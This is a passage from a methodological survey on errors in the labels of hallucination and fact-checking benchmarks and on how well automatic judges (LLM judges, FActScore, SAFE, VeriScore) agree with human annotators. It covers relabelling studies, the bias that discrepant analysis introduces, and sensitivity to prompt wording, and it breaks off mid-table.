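In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked labels from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including RAGTruth and TOFUEVAL. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the label says whether the document supports the statement, so the criterion is reference faithfulness. Before the check, the team used a language model to discard statements that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" is unclear. They also removed statements that closely copied the document. These filters eliminated about 45% of the items. The team then balanced the rest so that about half were supported, which left 1,749 items.

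Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the published label on about 40% of the items. One LLM judge then checked whether the explanations covered every important part of the statement, another whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and a third whether each step was sound. People inspected only the 344 items whose explanations passed all three checks.

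Five of the paper's authors did this inspection, two to each item. They read the model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, the item counted as mislabelled if they both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model error if they both judged it incorrect. All other items counted as ambiguous. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the team rechecked the disagreements to make sure they were not slips.

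| Verdict | Items | Share of the 344 inspected | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The models were clearly wrong in only a fifth of these disputes. This figure somewhat understates how often they were wrong, because the LLM judges had already removed the disputes in which the models argued badly. The annotators also read the models' arguments before deciding and may have been swayed by them, as the medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study may have been swayed by comments.

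Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

| Type of ambiguity | Share | What makes the label debatable |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or indirect. For example, the statement has a person's full name and the document does not. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has several reasonable readings, or the statement is vague. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The verdict depends on a fact outside the document, such as that H₂O is water. |
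| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on rounding. For example, the document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000. |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Some items belong to more than one type. In one item, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the football club Manchester United and concluded that the document supported the statement. An annotator who did not know the nickname could reasonably have decided that it did not.

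Judging by the totals before and after the revision, more than half of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". Among items from one set of CNN news summaries, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. The original annotators had therefore often marked supported statements as hallucinated, whereas the annotators in Cecil and Freedman's medical study mostly overlooked errors. The method may partly explain this difference, because this kind of check finds an overlooked error only if a model flags it.

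Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, ran a similar check but did not show annotators the models' answers. They drew 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection of texts labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. GPT-4 and PaLM2 judged each item under four differently worded prompts, and their probabilities were averaged to give a joint verdict. When this verdict differed from the published label, two of the paper's authors independently labelled the item without seeing the verdict or the published label, then discussed their differences.

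| Dataset | Task | Models dispute the label | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

MNBM consists of the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" is labelled "inconsistent".

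These percentages mean that about 84 of the 182 disputed labels were wrong, so the published label was right slightly more often than the models. But when the models gave their verdict a probability above 95%, more than two thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

### Changes in scores and rankings

Seo and colleagues split their data into ClearFacts, the unambiguous items with corrected labels, and GrayFacts, the 159 ambiguous items with their original labels. They scored detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. The table shows seven of the nine detectors they ranked. MiniCheck is a small model trained for this task, and the others are general-purpose models given only an instruction.

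| Detector | All items, original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

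MiniCheck's fall from second place to fifth on ClearFacts exaggerates the change in its relative performance. With 1,749 items, each score has a standard error of about one point, so MiniCheck's original 0.7-point lead over o1 could have been chance. On ClearFacts, it is only half a point behind fourth place. Its drop from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind is a clearer result.

Removing the 159 ambiguous items is probably enough to put o1 ahead of MiniCheck. Macro F1 is close to the share of correct verdicts when the two labels are about equally common. Under that approximation, the removal would raise o1's score from 72.7 to about 79.0 and MiniCheck's from 73.4 to about 77.7. The corrected labels then widen o1's lead.

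On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, while guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source benchmarks labelled ambiguous cases in different ways. But the way items were selected would produce low scores even if every benchmark had used the same rule. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model's verdict differed from its label and came with a convincing reason. Other strong models' verdicts are likely to differ from that label too. A weaker model's verdicts resemble theirs less, so they match the labels more often. The scores therefore do not indicate which detector handles ambiguity best.

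Nahum and colleagues found a larger change in model rankings. They compared seven prompted language models with two smaller models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on other items from the same four datasets. On the corrected labels, AUROC rose by between 0.09 and 0.12 for every prompted model and fell for both fine-tuned ones. GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving from third place to first, while the fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 fell from 0.84 to 0.80, moving from second to eighth.

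A likely reason is that the fine-tuned models had learned from the published labels, including the wrong ones. When a model repeats the annotators' mistakes, its answers are scored as correct under the original test labels and as wrong once those labels are corrected. The selection of items for checking may also have favoured the prompted models, because the outputs of two of them, GPT-4 and PaLM2, determined which labels people rechecked.

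### A benchmark relabelled in full

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, avoided that problem by relabelling every item in POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models that accept images hallucinate objects. POPE uses 500 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset, whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture. For each photograph, a model answers six questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", three about annotated objects and three about unannotated ones. POPE has three versions, in which the unannotated objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often occur alongside the objects in the picture.

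Two people examined all 500 photographs and agreed on new labels. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Most wrong "yes" labels involved a similar or related object, such as a scooter recorded as a motorcycle or parsley recorded as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels involved things that were hard to see, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. A teddy bear recorded as a bear counted as ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions.

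A wrong "yes" label rewards a model for hallucinating. If the annotations list a motorcycle that is not there, a model that reports one is marked right, and a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong. The original labels therefore favoured models that often answer "yes".

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st of 17) | 91.3 (10th) |
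| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

InternVL2.5-78B seemed to miss 17% of the objects on the original labels, but only 7% on the new ones, because many of its "no" answers had been correct or had concerned ambiguous objects. With the new labels, the number of hallucinated objects in the random version roughly doubled for most models, rising from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B.

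Only 4.4 points separated all 17 models on the original labels, so the ranking was easy to change. Neuhaus and Hein also corrected labels and removed questions at the same time, so their scores combine the effects of both changes. But no model influenced which labels they checked, which makes this the cleanest evidence that ordinary annotation errors can change how models rank on a hallucination benchmark.

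### The error rate of SimpleQA

SimpleQA grades models against reference answers, so its equivalent of a wrong label is a reference answer that is false or open to dispute. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI estimated a 3% error rate by having a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. ChatGPT graded these answers and marked 56 as not matching the reference answers. The team read all 56 and found that ChatGPT had misgraded 15, the person had answered 7 incompletely, and in 6 the person had contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 are the basis for the 3% estimate.

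The remaining 28 cases, or 2.8%, revealed faults in the benchmark. One question did not specify whether the distance between two cities was by road or by air. In another case, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate is between about 2% and 4%. It could be higher, because the check misses any question on which all three people relied on the same mistaken source.

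Researchers at Google later cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), but few of the removals were related to wrong reference answers. The scores below are F1 values, which here combine the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct.

| Step | Questions removed | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score afterwards |
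|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 55.1 |
| Remove questions with a shared source page or similar wording | 1,662 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers | 809 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources | 145 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 0 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models answer correctly | 73 | 55.6 |

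Duplication was the largest problem. For example, the original benchmark contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team removed 3,326 questions, only 145 of them because sources conflicted, although it also corrected some answers without removing the question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score is only half a point above its original one because two changes nearly cancelled out. Revising the reference answers raised the score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4. The team then removed 73 easy questions to keep the benchmark difficult, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. Comparing only the first and last scores therefore understates how much the errors in SimpleQA mattered.

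Of the 4.4 points, 1.9 came from adding acceptable ranges, which made the labelling rule more lenient rather than correcting errors. For example, one question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the new rule accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. An answer of 2,111,532 is therefore now marked right, though it was wrong under the old rule. The old label was not a mistake, but the change is sensible if the aim is to test whether a model roughly knows the figure.

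The 145 questions removed for conflicting sources make up 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that stage, about four times OpenAI's estimate. The two figures are hard to compare because Haas and colleagues had already selected for difficulty. When they removed duplicates and balanced topics, they preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong reference answer usually meets that condition, because even a correct response is marked wrong. If 3% of all questions have wrong reference answers, and all three models are marked wrong on half of all questions, including nearly all the faulty ones, then the error rate among those difficult questions is about 6%.

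The same preference may explain most of the differences in how models' scores changed. Of 13 models, only GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new version than on the old one, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose failures determined which questions stayed, and the two Claude models are successors to another of the three. Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking, which otherwise stayed the same.

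### Errors that models and labels share

Reviewers who check only the items where a model disagrees with the label will miss errors that the models share with the original annotators. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks in areas such as arithmetic and reading comprehension by inspecting every item that at least one model got wrong. In their sample of SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they removed 66 of 250 questions as badly written and corrected 6 answers. They acknowledge that such counts are a lower bound, because every model might read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the answer.

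Diagnostic medicine calls this procedure discrepant analysis. A new test for an infection may be more sensitive than the established test researchers compare it with, in which case some of its apparent false alarms are real infections, as *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) describes. In discrepant analysis, a laboratory runs a further test on specimens where the first two disagree, revises the results, and recalculates the new test's accuracy. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that this usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is.

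The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers not to estimate accuracy this way. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* objects that the method assumes, without evidence, that two tests are right whenever they agree. Even a perfect further test can show only which of the two original tests is right more often, not by how much. For an unbiased estimate, the FDA wants laboratories to recheck at least some of the specimens on which the tests agreed.

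A small example shows how this affects a benchmark. Suppose 1,000 answers have yes-or-no hallucination labels, 100 of which are wrong. Detector A gives the wrong verdict on 20% of the answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A right | 720 | 80 |
| Detector A wrong | 180 | 20 |

A's verdict differs from the label on 260 answers, of which the label is right on 180 and wrong on 80. Experts review these 260 answers and judge them all correctly, which fixes the 80 wrong labels. They never see another 20 answers on which A and the label are both wrong, because there are only two possible verdicts and two wrong verdicts always match. The experts therefore report a label error rate of 8%, when the true rate is 10%.

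Now suppose detector B is also wrong on 20% of the answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's mistakes or to errors in the labels. The two detectors are equally accurate, but B was not used to choose which answers the experts read.

| Labels used for scoring | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Revised where A disagreed | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| Fully correct | 80.0% | 80.0% |

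On the revised labels, A gets credit for all 20 of the shared mistakes, which makes its score two points too high. B is usually right on those 20 answers and loses points for it. The revision brought both scores closer to their true values, but it also turned a tie into a lead of more than three points for A.

The distortion grows if A tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose A is still wrong on 200 answers, but the labels for 50 of those answers are also wrong. The experts then find only half of the 100 label errors. A scores 85% on the revised labels and B scores 77%.

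The study by Nahum and colleagues closely resembles this example. They kept the published label wherever the joint verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM2 agreed with it, so every correction moved a label towards that verdict. The joint verdict matched about 72% of the published labels and about 85% of the corrected ones. Even if the experts resolved every dispute correctly, the joint verdict's accuracy is at most about 85%, because any mistakes it shared with the published labels still count as correct.

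The bias does not explain the whole rise in scores. Llama 3 and Mistral were not used to choose which items the experts read, yet their AUROC rose by about as much as that of GPT-4 and PaLM2. This would be expected if most of the corrections were right and wrong labels had lowered all these models' scores. It is weaker evidence that prompted models outperform fine-tuned ones, because prompted models may share mistakes that fine-tuned models do not make.

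### Ways to reduce the bias

Seo and colleagues' ranking excludes the four models that raised the flags. This removes the most direct advantage, but relatives of those models stayed in, such as o1, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The scores show little sign of an advantage for relatives. On the revised data, o1 gained 12.7 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 11.2, while Qwen2.5 32B, which had no close relative among the four, gained 12.3. This comparison would not reveal an advantage that all large language models share over a specialised detector such as MiniCheck.

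Using several models to flag labels also helps if they make different mistakes. In the example above, detector A missed 20 of the 100 wrong labels. Four equally accurate models that flagged items independently would all miss the same wrong label only 0.16% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, they would still miss 20. Seo and colleagues used four models but lost some of the benefit at the next step, when LLM judges filtered out about half of the roughly 700 disputed labels before a person saw them. A model can correctly dispute a label but explain its reason badly, so some of the labels filtered out may have been wrong.

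Medical researchers can also resolve disagreements without changing the main result. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested specimens on which two tests for respiratory infections had disagreed, and its staff did not know the original results. The researchers reported the retest results separately and left the main agreement figures unchanged. Benchmark builders can similarly publish scores on both the original and revised labels, as Seo and colleagues and Nahum and colleagues did. Readers can then see how much a ranking depends on the revision, although both sets of scores have some bias.

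Seo and colleagues decided against reading the 1,405 items that their procedure had not selected, because preliminary experiments had suggested that few of them were faulty. Checking a random sample of those items would have let them estimate how many were. If two people had read 200 of them and found 4 wrong labels, the estimate for all 1,405 would be about 28. The total would then rise from 117 to about 145, or from 6.7% to 8.3% of the dataset. At the study's pace of about four minutes per item, this would have taken each annotator around 13 hours.

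The sample cannot identify every remaining error, but it can correct a detector's score. If $w$ is the share of items that people checked because of a flag, $s_f$ the detector's accuracy on those items, and $s_u$ its accuracy on a checked random sample of the rest, then its accuracy on the whole dataset is approximately

$$s = w\,s_f + (1-w)\,s_u.$$

Detector A disputed 260 of 1,000 labels and was correct in 80 of those cases, so $w=0.26$ and $s_f=80/260\approx 0.308$. It was also correct on 720 of the 740 answers where it agreed with the label, so a representative sample of those answers would give $s_u\approx 0.973$. The formula then gives 0.80, A's true accuracy, rather than the 0.82 that A scored on the revised labels. With a sample of 100, the margin of error would be more than two percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 0.80 from 0.82. With a sample of 500, it would be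 about one point.

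## How automatic labels compare with human labels

Most benchmarks contain too many answers for people to label, so their builders use a word-overlap formula or an LLM judge instead. These automatic labels are useful only if they roughly match the labels careful people would give. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 900 answers and found that the wording of a judge's instructions could matter more than the choice of judge.

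### The 900-answer experiment

The 300 questions came in nearly equal numbers from three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all of them. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 45% of Llama's answers, 38% of Gemma's and 51% of Mistral's. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, which gives the kappa of 0.808 mentioned earlier.

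Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers using different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and forbids outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, true information that is missing from the reference does not count as a hallucination, and the judge answers a short series of yes-or-no questions. The table shows the results for Mistral's 300 answers. A false alarm is a correct answer that the judge labels hallucinated, and a miss is a hallucinated answer that it labels correct.

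| Judge | $\kappa$, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses | $\kappa$, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
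| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers hallucinated, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had judged correct. It matched the annotator on 52% of the answers, while labelling every answer hallucinated would have matched on 51%. Under the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 raised 104 fewer false alarms but missed 17 hallucinated answers. The change of prompt raised its kappa somewhat less on the other models' answers, from 0.306 to 0.779 on Llama's and from 0.240 to 0.766 on Gemma's.

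Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. The human labels measure factual correctness, so this does not make it the better judge under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed that prompt literally, while Claude's verdicts were close to factual correctness, which the prompt had not mentioned. GPT-5.4 might have been the better choice for a builder who wanted strict faithfulness labels. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so their data cannot show which model judged it better. They also do not identify why the two models differ.

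The small judges instead missed hallucinations. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. All seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a preliminary test of six simple cases, one of which was a correct answer with additional true information. A judge can therefore apply a rule correctly in simple cases and still miss false details in ordinary answers.

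### Criterion or prompt structure

The correctness prompt is also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, and that alone could have helped the judges. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers under each of the four prompts.

| Criterion in the prompt | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
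|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | $\kappa$ 0.409 (266 false alarms, 13 misses) | $\kappa$ 0.305 (317 false alarms, 15 misses) |
| Factual correctness | $\kappa$ 0.714 (60 false alarms, 67 misses) | $\kappa$ 0.739 (56 false alarms, 60 misses) |

Changing the criterion in the short prompt from faithfulness to correctness changed the label on 30% of the answers and raised kappa by 0.305. Adding structure to the correctness prompt changed 4% of the labels and raised kappa by only 0.025. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered agreement with the annotator, perhaps because the judge then applied the unwanted criterion more strictly. A third main prompt, with extra rules for unusual cases, did not consistently improve on the correctness prompt.

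If the faithfulness prompt causes false alarms by penalizing additions, deleting the additions should make the false alarms disappear. In a further test of this, GPT-5.6 Sol took 140 answers that both annotators had judged correct and reduced each to its core, using only deletions. For example, one answer named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel and then described its plot and reception. GPT-5.6 Sol kept only the statement that named the novel. People checked the cuts and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs. The answers in these pairs averaged 48 words before the cuts and 16 after.

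GPT-5-mini then judged both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It labelled 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the short ones (23.2%) as hallucinated. Shortening changed 45 answers from a false alarm to a correct label and four the other way. The deleted text therefore caused more than half of the false alarms, though it included hedges and remarks about being an AI as well as true details. The remaining 32 false alarms must have other causes.

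### Word overlap and entailment

Programs that only compare an answer with the reference did worse than the better judges. Valjakka and colleagues tested an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. They labelled an answer hallucinated if the estimated probability that it followed from the reference was below 0.5. This rule flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, and its kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053 for the three answering models. An answer with a true addition does not follow from a reference of a few words, so the rule can flag correct answers even when the entailment model works as trained.

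ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, mostly erred in the other direction, with far more misses than false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues chose its threshold on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest, where its kappas were 0.35 to 0.47. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, had kappas of 0.32 to 0.49.

The misses are partly due to the low thresholds chosen. The threshold that agreed best with the annotator was 0.03 for Mistral's answers, 0.06 for Llama's and 0.07 for Gemma's, while the detector papers described earlier used 0.3 or 0.5. Those higher thresholds could not have agreed better with the annotator on these answers. The best threshold also differed between models, partly because overlap scores fall as answers get longer, so using one threshold for every model treats them unequally.

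### Limits of the experiment

The correctness prompt contains the annotators' own rules, which makes its large gain less surprising. The experiment shows that a judge agrees better with people when both follow the same definition, but it cannot show that factual correctness is the right definition for every benchmark.

Three small models answered English questions that had short reference answers. All the truth labels came from one annotator, and nobody recorded how often that annotator searched for evidence. Some of the judges' false alarms may be real errors that the annotator missed, as often happened in the medical study by Cecil and Freedman.

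Disagreement is more likely on long answers. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of another 258 answers, which had hit a length limit and stopped mid-text.

| Labeller compared with the main annotator | $\kappa$, complete answers | $\kappa$, cut-off answers |
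|---|---|---|
| Second annotator (300 answers) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On complete answers, the best automatic judges agreed with the main annotator about as often as a second person did. On the cut-off answers, which were also among the longest, the judges agreed with the main annotator much less often than the second person did. To give a long answer a single label, a labeller has to find and check every detail, which is one reason to split such answers into claims.

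### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore also has an automatic version, in which language models split a biography into facts and check each one against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues published the method in 2023, human checking cost about $4 per biography. They used the automatic version to score 6,500 biographies from 13 models. Checking them by hand would have cost $26,000.

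Two annotators who checked the same facts agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model wrote the text. The automatic version of this check estimated a model's overall score, its FActScore, with an error of less than 2%. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in that score, so more than 2% of the individual labels could have been wrong.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds two steps. After splitting the text into facts, a language model rewrites each one to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "the film" with its title, and discards those irrelevant to the question. It then runs up to five searches for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

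*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with human labels on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged each fact (Fleiss' kappa 0.77), and their majority verdict served as the correct label. FActScore agreed with that label on 70% of the facts and SAFE on 84%. The paper's own method, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts it cannot confirm there, agreed on 89%.

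Much of FActScore's shortfall arises because the annotators judged whether facts were true, while FActScore checked whether one Wikipedia article supported them. The error about Zamfir Arbore described earlier has the same cause. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which is in Wikipedia's article on the film but not in the one on Flaherty.

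These percentages are also a poor measure of how well the methods find false facts. Zhao and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies were supported. If the 786 test facts were similar, a program that accepted every fact would agree with the human labels about 90% of the time. A kappa for each method, or separate error rates for true and false facts, would have been more informative.

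### Errors in splitting

A program can make errors when it extracts facts from a response, before the facts are checked. In *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found that about 13% were incomplete. SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 facts per response and missed 1.24. An incomplete fact can be false even when the original sentence was true, and a missed fact is never checked.

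Other splitters did better. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 410 claims from 15 responses were checked; one misstated the response and 13 made sense only in context. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 text segments had problems after splitting, most of them minor. Simple splitting mistakes are therefore avoidable, but the checks defined problems differently, so their results can't be used to rank the splitters.

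Deciding what counts as one claim is harder. For *VISTA* (2025), annotators edited automatically generated lists of the claims in dialogue turns. On average, 75% of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both. Starting from the same automatic list probably raised this overlap. How the text is divided into claims affects verdicts, because a claim with several parts may be judged supported when the evidence covers only one of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error.

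The number of claims also affects a model's score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* using VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against ten web search results. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. In one biography, it counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person and marked both copies as supported.

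True but irrelevant claims raise the score in the same way. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore accepted claims such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens." When a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, the share of claims with support (precision) fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because people agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

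### Errors in checking

To test VeriScore, two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. For each claim, they judged whether the search results supported it. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled (kappa 0.50). VeriScore's verdicts matched theirs on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed (kappa 0.65).

VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of supported claims. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the claims it called unsupported had support. The untrained model in the study made 27.6 claims per biography, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0, or 43%. If the audit's rates applied to all of these claims, roughly 17, or 62%, would have support. However, the rates come only from claims on which both human labelers agreed, and may differ for harder ones.

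The choice of evidence has a similar effect. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. This was because Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. By comparison, none of the study's five methods for training models to be more factual changed precision on the biographies by more than 7 points. Two methods that had scored below the untrained model scored above it when the evidence changed. If a benchmark labels claims false when no support is found, its scores therefore depend partly on the evidence searched.

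Later tools try to reduce such errors by reading more of each source. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), one of them, FaStFact, uses large sections of documents because search snippets often lack the necessary information.

When automatic and human labels differ, the human label is sometimes wrong. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims in news reports and agreed only moderately with each other, with an alpha of 0.39. An LLM judge reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against their final labels. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, the experts had labelled as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

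*DeepFact* (2026) reports a more one-sided result for ExpertQA, a dataset labelled by experts. An automatic checker disagreed with the label on 90 of 200 claims. Experts judged 30 of those claims again without knowing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. Like the relabelling studies above, both reviews covered only disputed labels, so neither measures the checker's overall accuracy. The experts in the DeepFact review could also use language models, which may make the same mistakes as the checker.

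*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudged the accuracy of whole systems by inconsistent amounts. A checker with a small average error on one system may have a larger one on another, which can put models in the wrong order in a ranking. The analysis assumed that the human labels were accurate, so some of the inconsistency may come from errors in those labels.

### Judges in recent evaluations

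Researchers still use SimpleQA's grading prompt in 2026 and have applied it to other question sets. In the main human check of its judge, described earlier, OpenAI's team read only the answers that ChatGPT had rejected, so the check did not measure how often ChatGPT accepted wrong ones.

Amatya and colleagues used this prompt with GPT-4o to grade answers to SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, then graded them again with gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI. Up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed, depending on the answering model. The share of answers labeled correct rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points, because many changes cancelled out. The two models with by far the lowest scores stayed at the bottom, but the top two swapped places. Large differences between models can therefore remain after a change of judge, even when many individual labels change. Detector scores are more sensitive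 to the choice of judge because they depend on the individual labels.

Some teams test their judge model against human labels on their own task. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to label claims in models' medical reasoning. Two of them labelled 250 claims and 100 pairs of claims without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the model's labels and theirs was about as high as agreement between the two people, or higher. Agreement was weakest on whether two claims contradicted each other, and the team treats its results on that question with caution. This kind of check takes little work, but if the two people often disagree, a judge model that matches them equally well may still be unreliable.

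### Judges that grade their own family

A judge model may favour answers from its own family of models. This might be because it rates a familiar style more highly, or because it accepts false statements that it would also make. A low hallucination rate for that family doesn't prove bias, since those models may be more accurate. Testing for bias requires comparing the judge's labels with human labels and with those of other judges.

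Valjakka and colleagues' data allow a small test because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered questions and also judged answers. The researchers draw no conclusions from these cases. The table shows the share of answers each labeller marked as hallucinated. The judges used the correctness prompt.

| Labeller | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers |
|---|---|---|
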